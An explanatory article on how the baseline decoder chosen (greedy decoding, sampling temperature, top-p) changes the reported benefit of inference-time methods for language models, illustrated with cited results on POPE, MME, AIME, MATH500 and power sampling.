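# How the choice of baseline decoder changes the reported benefit of inference-time methods

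## Decoding, inference-time methods and what a reported gain measures

An inference-time method changes how a trained language model produces its output without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some of these methods aim to reduce invented objects in image captions, while others aim for more correct answers in mathematics or steadier performance on altered inputs. Researchers report the benefit as a gain, which is the method's score on a test minus the score of a plainer procedure, the baseline, for the same model and questions. A language model needs a rule for turning its probabilities into words before it can write anything, so no score exists for "the model with nothing applied". Even the plainest baseline uses one of several possible rules, and the scores of two such rules can differ by more than a method's score differs from its baseline's.

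### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

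Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model outputs this entire distribution and does not single out a "best" word. The decoder is the separate rule that picks the next token. It adds that token to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until the text ends.

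In this simplified example, an image-captioning model is describing a photograph of a dog on a rug. It has written "A dog lying on the", and we assume its vocabulary has only four tokens. The table gives the probability that each decoder writes each token next.

| Next token | Logit | Plain sampling (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
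| rug | 2.0 | 53.2% | 70.4% | 40.4% | 54.7% | 100% |
| sofa | 1.5 | 32.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% | 33.1% | 0% |
| floor | 0.5 | 11.9% | 3.5% | 19.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| surfboard | −1.0 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it writes "rug" every time.

Plain sampling draws each token at random from the model's distribution. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. In the example, "surfboard" has a probability of 2.6%. If each of a caption's 20 steps carried the same risk of an absurd token, roughly four captions in ten would contain at least one, and the model would then continue as if that token were correct. Aboulalaâ calculates that a bad draw is practically certain over 500 tokens with a 3% risk at each. These estimates are rough because the actual risk varies from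 step to step and an unlikely token is not necessarily wrong.

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before softmax. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a T above 1 flattens it. Greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to 0. At any temperature above 0, even an unlikely token such as "surfboard" has some chance of being sampled.

Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, removes the unlikely tokens outright. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, define it as follows: keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescale them to sum to 1, and draw from those. In the example "rug" and "sofa" reach 85.5%, which falls short of 0.9. Adding "floor" brings the total to 97.4%, so three tokens stay and "surfboard" goes. The size of the set changes with the model's confidence. Had "rug" held 95%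 by itself, top-p sampling would have kept only that token, and on that step it would have been greedy decoding under another name. (Top-k sampling, a close relative, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.)

Beam search looks for a probable text rather than a probable next token. At each step it extends several partial texts by every possible token and keeps the most probable few. Suppose the most likely token after "rug" has probability 0.40, while a full stop after "sofa" has probability 0.90. Greedy decoding has already chosen "rug", so its two-token continuation has probability 0.532 × 0.40 = 0.213. A beam of width 2 also keeps "sofa", whose continuation has probability 0.323 × 0.90 = 0.290, so it selects that one. A text that is more probable under the model is not necessarily true, and in this example the more probable caption is wrong.

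How well each decoder does depends a good deal on the task. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns, an open-ended writing task, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university and plain sampling gradually became incoherent. Beam search has a long record of good results in translation and captioning, which leave less freedom in what to write. However, the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string.

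One-word answers are a simpler case. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), a model is asked whether a picture contains a cell phone and assigns a probability of 91.2% to "No", the right answer. Greedy decoding always gets this question right, while plain sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. If the model had favoured the wrong answer, sampling would have done better. Greedy decoding therefore scores higher over a whole test of this kind only when the model gives the right answer the higher probability on most of the questions.

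### Kinds of inference-time method

The decoders above are the plain procedures. Inference-time methods add something to them, and most belong to one of four families.

- Changing token scores: the method edits the logits before the decoder picks, as in contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores from a deliberately weakened run or model.
- Drawing many answers: the model answers the same question several times, and then either a scoring model picks the best answer (best-of-N) or the most frequent answer wins (self-consistency).
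- Revising an answer: the model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, usually for a set number of rounds.
- Steering activations: the method adds a chosen vector to the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to the logits, so as to push the output towards some property such as truthfulness.

A method of this sort still requires a choice of decoder. Welleck and colleagues point out that best-of-N works with any procedure that can supply the candidate answers, so somebody has to pick a temperature for it too. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, describe self-consistency as replacing greedy decoding with a majority vote over sampled reasoning paths. This changes both the decoder, from greedy to sampling, and the number of answers, from one to many, so a gain over greedy decoding measures the combined effect.

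### One method score, three gains

Suppose a new method scores 74.0% on a test of short factual answers. The figures are invented, and every row uses the same model and questions.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Method score | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 66.0% | 74.0% | +8.0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 72.0% | 74.0% | +2.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 75.0% | 74.0% | −1.0 |

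All three subtractions are correct. A reader who uses plain sampling would gain from the method, but one who already decodes greedily would lose a point by adopting it. An abstract that reports "an improvement of 8 points" without the baseline is of little use to either reader. On long reasoning problems, the rows could be in a quite different order, with greedy decoding at the bottom.

Yin and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding, which weakens the comparison run by distorting the image. They used the perception part of MME, a test of image understanding scored in points rather than percentages. With sampling, the method scored 1361.7, compared with 1282.1 for sampling alone and 1475.1 for greedy decoding alone. Its score was therefore 79.6 points above the sampling baseline but 113.4 below the greedy one. With greedy decoding, the method scored 1389.9, still 85.2 points below greedy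 decoding alone.

An answer prior is a model's tendency to favour one answer, such as "No", regardless of the question. On yes/no tests, its usual sign is the yes rate, the share of questions the system answers "Yes". If half of the right answers are "Yes" but a model says it 39% of the time, the model probably leans towards "No", and a method can raise accuracy merely by making it say "Yes" more often.

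A robustness gain is a reduction in how much performance falls when someone alters or attacks the inputs or draws them from a different distribution. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that one captioning system put invented objects into 8.4% of its captions on a standard test set and 11.3% on a set built around pairs of objects that had not occurred together in training, a worsening of 2.9 points. A method that went from 8.4% to 10.0% would worsen by 1.6 points, a robustness gain of 1.3 points with no gain on the standard set. Rohrbach and colleagues trained the system separately for each set, so their figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure the fragility of a single trained model. The calculation uses the baseline's score on both kinds of input, and the baseline's decoder can affect both scores.

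### The tests

POPE measures whether a vision-language model reports objects that are not in an image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses six questions for each of 500 photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer is "Yes" for exactly half of them. In the three settings, the absent objects are chosen at random, from objects common across the whole collection, or from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The last setting is the hardest. One model tested answered "Yes" to every question in two of the settings and scored 50% on both.

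CHAIR measures invented objects in free captions, and lower scores are better. Rohrbach and colleagues defined a per-object version, which is the share of all mentioned objects that are not in the image, and a per-caption version, which is the share of captions with at least one such object. If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, and only the bench is missing from the image, the caption scores one third on the per-object version and counts as a full failure on the per-caption version. Both versions cover only 80 common kinds of object.

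*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens if you smash a mirror. In its main form, the model writes an answer with greedy decoding, and a judge marks it true or false. The multiple-choice form compares the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made true and false answers. The model generates no text in this form, so the choice between greedy decoding and sampling does not affect the result, although a method that edits the token scores can still change it.

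The mathematics sets differ mainly in difficulty and size. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. About 1,000 of them are set aside for testing. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH500 as 500 competition problems that cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, selected from a larger set of 12,500. AIME is an American competition for strong school students. It has 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the score on a year's set by 3.3 percentage points.

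AIME solutions are long, and a model may not finish them. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that one model under greedy decoding reached an answer on only 11 of the 30 problems from 2025 (36.7%), and that all 11 answers were correct. The test compared older problems with newer ones, not different decoders, so it does not show how much greedy decoding contributed to the failures to finish. It does show that a score on problems with long solutions can depend as much on finishing as on reasoning well.

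Much of this material is now too easy for the strongest current models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that Grok-3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 on release. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MATH500, though developers may leave a test out for reasons other than saturation. Saturation limits the possible gain, since no method can add more than 3 points to a baseline of 97%. Gains on these sets therefore mean most for smaller or older models, which still have room to improve.

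### Why authors run their own baselines

A new method can seldom be compared directly with a published score, because a benchmark usually supplies questions and a scoring rule but leaves much of the set-up open. One example is CHAIR, which measures how often image captions mention invented objects. The set-up in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), which follows an earlier paper, uses 500 randomly selected images, greedy decoding and beam search of width 5, and a limit of 512 new tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) has the same limit, and its prompt asks for a description "in detail". Such differences can change the score considerably. When Li and colleagues changed the request from "a short caption" to "a brief description", the share of LLaVA's captions with invented objects rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the captions also grew longer. The decoder also affects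 the score. For one captioning system, Rohrbach and colleagues measured 12.2% with a beam of width 5 and 10.8% with greedy decoding (a beam of width 1).

Subtracting somebody else's published baseline score from one's own would include all of these differences in the gain. Rerunning the baseline with the same model, prompt, images and length limit avoids this, and a new model may have no published baseline score anyway. Some benchmark designers try to limit the choice of settings; Lin and colleagues, for example, recommend that others reuse their prompts and settings, with the temperature at zero. Commercial interfaces also limit the choice. Welleck and colleagues observe that these interfaces increasingly withhold token probabilities and let users set only a few numbers, such as the temperature, and that OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search when they wrote.

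The people who design a method normally also choose the baseline it is compared with. They pick the baseline's decoder and temperature, or accept the software library's defaults, and they know their own method far better than the baseline. This can produce a weak baseline unintentionally, and the published gain will look the same whether or not the weakness was intended.

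## Choosing the plain decoder to compare against

The right baseline depends on the question the evaluator wants to answer. Three questions cover most cases, and each requires a different plain decoder.

- Is the method better than what users now run? The baseline is the decoder in the product or library they use, with its default settings.
- Is the method better than the best setting users could have for free? The baseline is the strongest plain decoder available, even if nobody currently uses it.
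- Does the claimed mechanism work? The baseline uses the same decoder as the method and lacks only the part that the authors credit with the gain.

A single baseline rarely answers every question about a method's benefit. Suppose a captioning method samples at temperature 1 and is said to make better use of the image. Plain sampling at temperature 1 is a sensible baseline for testing that explanation, but the comparison doesn't show whether greedy decoding would have produced better captions than either.

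Comparing a method only with sampling is defensible, because many people deploy models with sampling and the gain is real for them. But those users could also switch to greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. In the MME tests by Yin and colleagues, that switch added 193.0 points, while adopting visual contrastive decoding added 79.6. Greedy decoding also takes less compute, because contrastive decoding runs the model twice. Recommending contrastive decoding to someone who samples would therefore be bad advice, even though the reported gain is accurate.

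A sampling baseline is easier to justify when users need sampling. Someone who wants ten different openings for a story cannot use greedy decoding, which would normally return the same opening ten times. Sampling is also a reasonable baseline where greedy decoding performs worse, as it often does in long reasoning. In either case, a paper should explain the choice and use the same sampling settings as those users.

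### Greedy decoding and sampling on one-word answers

When the answer is a single token, the expected scores of both decoders follow directly from the model's probabilities. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to the right answer on question i, and let N be the number of questions:

expected score of plain sampling = (1/N) Σ p_i

score of greedy decoding = (number of questions where the right answer ranks first) / N

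Plain sampling therefore scores the mean probability on the right answer, while greedy decoding scores the share of questions where that answer ranks first.

Consider a model that answers yes/no questions and always assigns 80% probability to its preferred answer. It is calibrated, so that answer is right 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always gives the preferred answer and scores 80%. Sampling gives the preferred answer only 80% of the time. It is right when it draws the preferred answer and that answer is correct (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or when it draws the other answer and the preferred one is wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so it scores 68%.

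In this example, a method that only moves all the probability onto the preferred answer scores 80%. A paper that compares it with plain sampling can report a gain of 12 points, but the gain over greedy decoding is zero. A plausibility constraint, which removes tokens far less probable than the top one, can have this effect by itself.

For a calibrated model with confidence c on every yes/no question, the gap between the two decoders is (2c − 1)(1 − c). It peaks at 12.5 points when c is 75%, then falls to 8 points at 90% and about 1 point at 99%. This error can therefore only be small when the model is nearly certain of every answer or is guessing.

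Greedy decoding loses this advantage when the model has a strong prior towards one answer. On a test with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, a model that leans towards "No" might give "No" a probability of 90% when "No" is right, but give "Yes" only 40% when "Yes" is right. Greedy decoding would answer "No" to every question and score 50%, while sampling would score the average of 90% and 40%, which is 65%. Greedy decoding is the weaker baseline here, so comparing against it would inflate a method's gain.

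### The settings people use

"Sampling" covers a range of settings. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists several default or recommended temperatures as of July 2026. The table below applies each one to the imaginary calibrated model that is always 80% sure, with no tokens cut off, so the scores do not measure the products named.

| Where the setting comes from | Temperature | Score with sampling | Gain of a method that only restores greedy behaviour |
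|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic API references | 1.0 | 68.0% | +12.0 |
| llama.cpp, a program for running models locally | 0.8 | 71.0% | +9.0 |
| Configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6 | 74.6% | +5.4 |
| Mistral's pages for its instruct models | 0.15 | 80.0% | 0.0 |

A paper whose baseline samples at temperature 1 can therefore overstate a method's benefit to people who run the model at its default temperature. People who follow Mistral's advice already sample almost greedily.

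Truncation rules such as top-p also change the baseline, and their effect depends on whether they are applied before or after temperature. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the widely used libraries HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, whereas llama.cpp truncates first by default. For the same imaginary model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, applying temperature first raises the preferred answer's probability to 91%, so top-p discards the other answer and the baseline scores 80.0%, the same as greedy decoding. If top-p comes first, the preferred answer has a probability of only 80%, so both answers survive and the baseline scores 74.6%. Two papers could therefore both report "temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9" and have baselines 5.4 points apart.

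People who use hosted models may not have all these options. The OpenAI and Anthropic references give a default temperature, but a provider can restrict the setting for particular models. Anyone who evaluates a hosted model should check whether it accepts the requested temperature and record the result. If it doesn't, that model's users can't simply switch to greedy decoding.

### Where greedy decoding was the stronger baseline

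The calculation for one-word answers only partly applies to longer answers. Plain sampling's expected score is still the average probability that a sampled text ends in the right answer. But greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and the resulting text may not end in the answer the model reaches most often, so comparing the two methods requires an experiment.

Song, Wang and colleagues made this comparison for models of that period in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024). They ran each model once with greedy decoding and between 16 and 128 times with plain sampling, then averaged the sampled scores. The table shows four of their models on GSM8K, on the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval, and on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. Each cell gives the greedy score, then the average sampled score.

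| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on mathematics and code for every model tested. The differences were small for GPT-4-Turbo but could be very large for small models. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, for example, scored 63.1% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 36.5% with sampling. On that model, a method could gain more than 26 points over plain sampling and still be no better than greedy decoding. On AlpacaEval, sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models. Sampling also did better in some other cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of multiple-choice knowledge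 questions, where it scored 50.7% with sampling and 47.8% with greedy decoding.

The decoder could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding (23.7 vs. 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 vs. 18.4).

Song and colleagues also give an example of a question that greedy decoding got right and 89% of 128 sampled answers got wrong. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost per class exceeds $10. The answer is 4, since he must attend six. The greedy solution calculates that each class costs $6 and subtracts 6 from 10, which gives the right number through faulty reasoning. Greedy decoding's advantage on a test can include some luck of this kind, which is a reason to look at a sample of the outputs as well as the score.

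These results all come from models from 2024 or earlier, none of which writes the very long reasoning that newer models do. They still apply fairly well to short answers from ordinary chat models. La Rosa's tests on newer open models found that truncation makes little difference at common temperatures for many of them. On six models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose, no truncation rule beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test had already dropped by 8 points at temperature 1, and two truncation rules added about 11 points there, so plain sampling at temperature 1 is a weak baseline for a model like that, even compared with other sampling baselines.

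### Where greedy decoding is weak: long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens. At such lengths, greedy decoding often repeats the same text until it reaches the token limit without giving an answer.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens. They gave nine open reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 consecutive pieces of text) at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature 0 for seven of the models.

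| Model | Size (parameters) | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |

Within a family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 models, which were trained on text written by QwQ-32B, looped far more than QwQ-32B did. Most models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13% for the smallest OpenThinker3), so greedy decoding tends to lower scores more on harder tests. For all nine models, looping decreased as the temperature rose.

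Loop rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the definition of a loop. When Pipis and colleagues counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times, QwQ's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read some of the extra cases and found nearly all were harmless, such as a formula the model kept reusing.

#### Why the most probable step can be the wrong one

Part of their explanation is a short mathematical result, Proposition 3.1. At some point in its working, a model can take an easy action, such as restating a fact, or a hard one, such as the next step of a proof. There are n equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct hard action. In the training text, the easy action comes next with probability p and the correct hard action with probability 1 − p.

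If the model being trained cannot distinguish the n contexts, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. The probabilities that best fit the training text match the average frequencies, so the easy action gets p and each hard action gets (1 − p)/n.

When p = 0.2 and n = 10, the correct hard action appears 80% of the time in the training text. The trained model gives the easy action a probability of 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 evenly among the 10 hard actions, giving each 0.08. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action every time. It does so whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 4 in this example. If the easy action leads back to the same point, as restating a fact may do, the model repeats it indefinitely.

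Sampling eventually escapes the loop, but slowly, because it takes the correct hard step on only 8% of visits to that point. If every other action eventually leads back there and each visit is independent, the model needs 12.5 visits on average, compared with 1.25 for a model that had learned the training text perfectly. This agrees with the paper's finding that the small models still wrote longer responses than the large ones at temperatures where loops had largely disappeared.

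The proposition is an extreme case, since a real model can usually tell contexts apart to some degree. A test on one AIME problem gives it some support. Pipis and colleagues cut off the smallest OpenThinker3 model's reasoning just before its final loop. They then sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, used as a judge, found a key insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's.

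Loops can also arise in a model that has learned its task almost perfectly. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task, searching five branches for a goal, with the branches chosen at random in the training examples. The model learned to assign slightly higher probability to particular branches, and greedy decoding kept returning to those. The model scored 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% at the higher temperatures tested.

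#### What looping does to a baseline

Roush and colleagues compared greedy decoding with several sampling rules on recent competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. On AIME and HMMT, another school mathematics competition, six models averaged 30.6% with greedy decoding and 42.4% with top-p at 0.95 and temperature 0.6. On AIME and the hardest MATH500 problems, the corresponding averages for four models were 42.1% and 57.2%. Between 50% and 61% of the greedy solutions ended in a loop. A method that only prevented loops could therefore show a gain of 12 to 15 points over greedy decoding, which users could also get by changing the temperature.

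Some sampled baselines are weak, however. Raising the temperature to 1.3 under the same top-p rule lowered the scores to 27.4% and 39.2%, below greedy decoding. At temperature 0.6, one strict truncation rule that usually leaves a single candidate token scored 31.2% on the first set, barely better than greedy.

The size of the penalty also depends on the model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on various selections of problems and scored them on six mathematics tests, using both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.6. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they report average scores 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling, although their table also includes one version with a gap of 10.5. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the two scores never differed by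 more than 1.7 points after training. Before training, this model scored 22.8% with greedy decoding and 19.9% with sampling. Part of the DeepSeek model's gap may come from the token limits, which were 12,288 for greedy decoding and 32,768 for sampling. A fair comparison would use the same limit for both.

The problem persists when a model's weights are stored at lower precision. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of responses that hit the token limit from 26.2% to 13.2%. The responses were also shorter on average, so the more accurate baseline needed less compute.

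*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) shows how DEER, an early-exit method that stops the reasoning once the model seems confident enough in its answer, can look helpful or harmful depending on the baseline. Jayabahu and Adeleke ran DEER with greedy decoding on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Greedy decoding without DEER often hit the 16,000-token limit, so they compared DEER with a matching greedy run instead of their sampled scores.

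| Problem set | Greedy | Greedy with DEER | Sampling | DEER's gain over greedy | DEER's gain over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out problems | 66.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% | +5.0 | −13.5 |
| AMC | 77.1% | 68.7% | 81.3% | −8.4 | −12.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 40.0% | 51.2% | −6.7 | −11.2 |
| MATH500 | 87.6% | 83.6% | 93.4% | −4.0 | −9.8 |

Greedy decoding is the right baseline for studying the mechanism, because it holds the decoder fixed and isolates the effect of the early exit. On the held-out problems, DEER raised accuracy by 5 points, partly by ending loops that greedy decoding had fallen into. For someone who already samples, switching to greedy decoding with DEER would lower accuracy by 13.5 points on the same problems, but it would also shorten the reasoning by more than half. Such a user most needs a comparison of sampling with and without DEER, which the table doesn't include.

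Some authors choose greedy decoding because it seems cautious. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that sampling at temperature 0.6 improved both its model and the base model, mainly by reducing repetition, but used greedy decoding in its main comparison to avoid overestimating its model's performance and to make the work easier to reproduce. Reproducibility is a good reason, but the argument about overestimating is weaker, because lowering both scores does not guarantee a smaller difference between them. If a method shortens the reasoning, it may leave less room for loops, and greedy decoding then lowers the baseline's score more than the method's. For example, if the baseline scores 50% and the method 51% with sampling, greedy decoding might reduce those scores to 35% and 45%, increasing the gain from 1 point to 10.

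Developers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). For Qwen3's thinking mode, *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the recommended settings as temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. These settings make a good default baseline for long reasoning because users are likely to follow them and they were chosen independently of the new method being tested.

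### A baseline for each kind of task

The table gives a starting point for each kind of task, but the right choice also depends on the model. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, greedy decoding badly hurt only one of the two models on the same mathematics tests. When it is unclear which row applies, the evaluator can run both greedy decoding and the developer's recommended settings on a small separate set of questions and count the unfinished answers.

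| Task | Main baseline | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no and other one-word answers | Greedy decoding | The yes rate; if greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer every time, the score of plain sampling too |
| Short captions | Greedy decoding | The method's own decoder without the method |
| Short mathematics and code from ordinary chat models | Greedy decoding | The developer's default sampling settings |
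| Long reasoning | The developer's recommended sampling settings, averaged over several runs | The share of responses that reach the token limit; a greedy run if the method decodes greedily |
| Open-ended writing and chat | The sampling settings that users run | Greedy decoding |
| Methods that draw many answers | A majority vote over equally many plain samples | A single greedy answer |
| Ready-made answers scored by their probability | The unmodified model's probabilities | No decoder, since the model generates no text |

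## Tuning the baseline as hard as the method

A baseline that uses sampling instead of greedy decoding still needs a temperature, and often a truncation rule with its own parameter. People developing a method may try dozens of settings for it, then run the baseline once at the library's default temperature. Part of the gain they measure then comes from the extra tuning.

### Why more tries give a higher score

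Suppose two methods are equally good, and every setting of either one has a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 200 questions, a measured score varies around 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points, because √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. Someone who tries several settings and reports the best score is then reporting the luckiest one. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score is:

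| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
| 5 | 73.8% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 20 | 76.1% |

Trying ten settings for the method and one for the baseline produces an expected gain of 5 points, even though the two are equally accurate. On fresh questions, both would score about 70%. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same questions, so their chance errors are partly correlated.

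Extra tries also help when some settings are truly better than others. Suppose that, for both the baseline and the new method, one setting in five reaches 72% and the rest reach 66%. If the baseline gets one random try, it averages 67.2%. If the new method gets ten, its best setting averages 71.4%, because ten tries include a good setting about 89% of the time. This 4.2-point gap would persist on fresh questions, since the baseline was running at a worse setting on average. A separate tuning set therefore corrects for lucky scores, but removing this gap requires searching equally hard for the baseline's settings.

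### Power sampling and a free change of temperature

Reinforcement learning, a form of further training that rewards correct answers, makes models much better at mathematics. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed an inference-time method, power sampling, that gets a similar improvement from a base model (one without such training). If p(x) is the model's probability of writing the complete text x, power sampling aims to draw texts from

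π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α

where the sum runs over every possible text y. Karan and Du use α = 4, so a solution that is twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Nobody can compute that sum, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. It works in blocks:

1. Write the next 192 tokens at temperature 1/α, which is 0.25.
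2. Pick a random position in everything written so far, keep the text before it, and rewrite the rest at the same temperature.
3. Accept the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]). Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x, and the q terms correct for the rewriting procedure's own preferences.
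4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block, up to 3,072 tokens in all.

The procedure returns one answer and never consults the correct one, though it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Without steps 2 and 3, it would simply be sampling at temperature 0.25, which makes that temperature a natural baseline. Karan and Du report it alongside plain sampling:

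| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Gain over plain sampling | Gain over low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | +25.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | +20.8 | +7.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | +10.8 | +3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | +51.9 | +14.7 |

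The paper highlights gains of 25.2 and 51.9 points. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 19.4 of the 25.2 points come from lowering the sampling temperature, which takes no extra compute. The low-temperature scores are in the main table, but the chart at the front of the paper leaves them out. The paper's main claim, that power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning (78.5% on the same model and test), doesn't depend on the plain-sampling baseline.

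The remaining 5.8 points could still partly reflect better tuning of power sampling. The low-temperature scores come from a single temperature, 0.25, according to the list of baselines in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Karan and Du compared several values of α on MATH500 and found 4 the best, and the baseline's temperature is the reciprocal of that value. Ordinary sampling might do better at another temperature, such as 0.1 or 0.6. The tuning advantage on MATH500 may well be small, though, since power sampling's accuracy was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more.

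The problem is easier to see on AlpacaEval, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.05 with plain sampling at temperature 1, 5.29 at low temperature and 8.59 with power sampling. Power sampling's gain over low temperature is 3.3 points, but tuning the baseline over a range of temperatures that included 1 would have reduced that gain to 1.5 at most.

#### What a rerun found

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, developed a variant of power sampling and reran the original as one of their baselines. These are their MATH500 scores, averaged over eight runs:

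| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Added by temperature | Added by power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% | 62.3% | 67.4% | +26.4 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +18.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1% | 68.3% | 73.1% | +18.2 | +4.8 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 55.5% | 66.4% | 68.7% | +10.9 | +2.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 42.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% | +2.4 | +3.8 |

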